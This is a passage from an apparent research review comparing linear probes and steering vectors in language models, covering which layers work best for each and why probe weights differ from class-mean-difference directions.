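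The gap between peaks can also exaggerate the disagreement between probing and steering. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the probe had reached 95% of its best accuracy by layer 20, where steering peaked. The first layer where the probe came close to its best accuracy would therefore have been a good place to steer, even though the layer with the highest accuracy was a poor one. When a probe curve is this flat, a small fluctuation can move its peak by many layers.

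This may be why the results for $d'$ look so different. $d'$ is a reading score, because it measures how well the steering direction separates the two classes, yet choosing a layer by $d'$ usually gave a good steering layer. Hundia and colleagues scored the same direction they used for steering, while Wang and colleagues trained a separate probe and tested how well it transferred from sound and images to text. The two diffusion models give another reason to doubt a general rule. They share an architecture but not a training objective, and the best layers differed in one and coincided in the other.

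Reading and steering can also favour different directions within a single layer. Sadeghi and Becker tested a family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the class averages, $\Sigma_W$ describes how states vary within each class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A large $\lambda$ gives the plain difference between the averages. A smaller one adjusts for variation within the classes, which usually makes a better probe.

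A probe's weights can point in a different direction from the difference between class averages. In the earlier example with hidden state $(s+n,\ n)$, the best probe uses the second coordinate to cancel the noise, but the class averages differ only in the first. A steering vector that follows the probe's weights therefore uses part of its length to change the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with $s$.

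For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, steering worked better with directions closer to the plain difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A good probe reused as a steering vector may therefore have a weak effect, even at a layer where the information is easy to read. A developer who wants to both detect and change a behaviour should fit the probe and the steering vector separately, even if both end up at the same layer.
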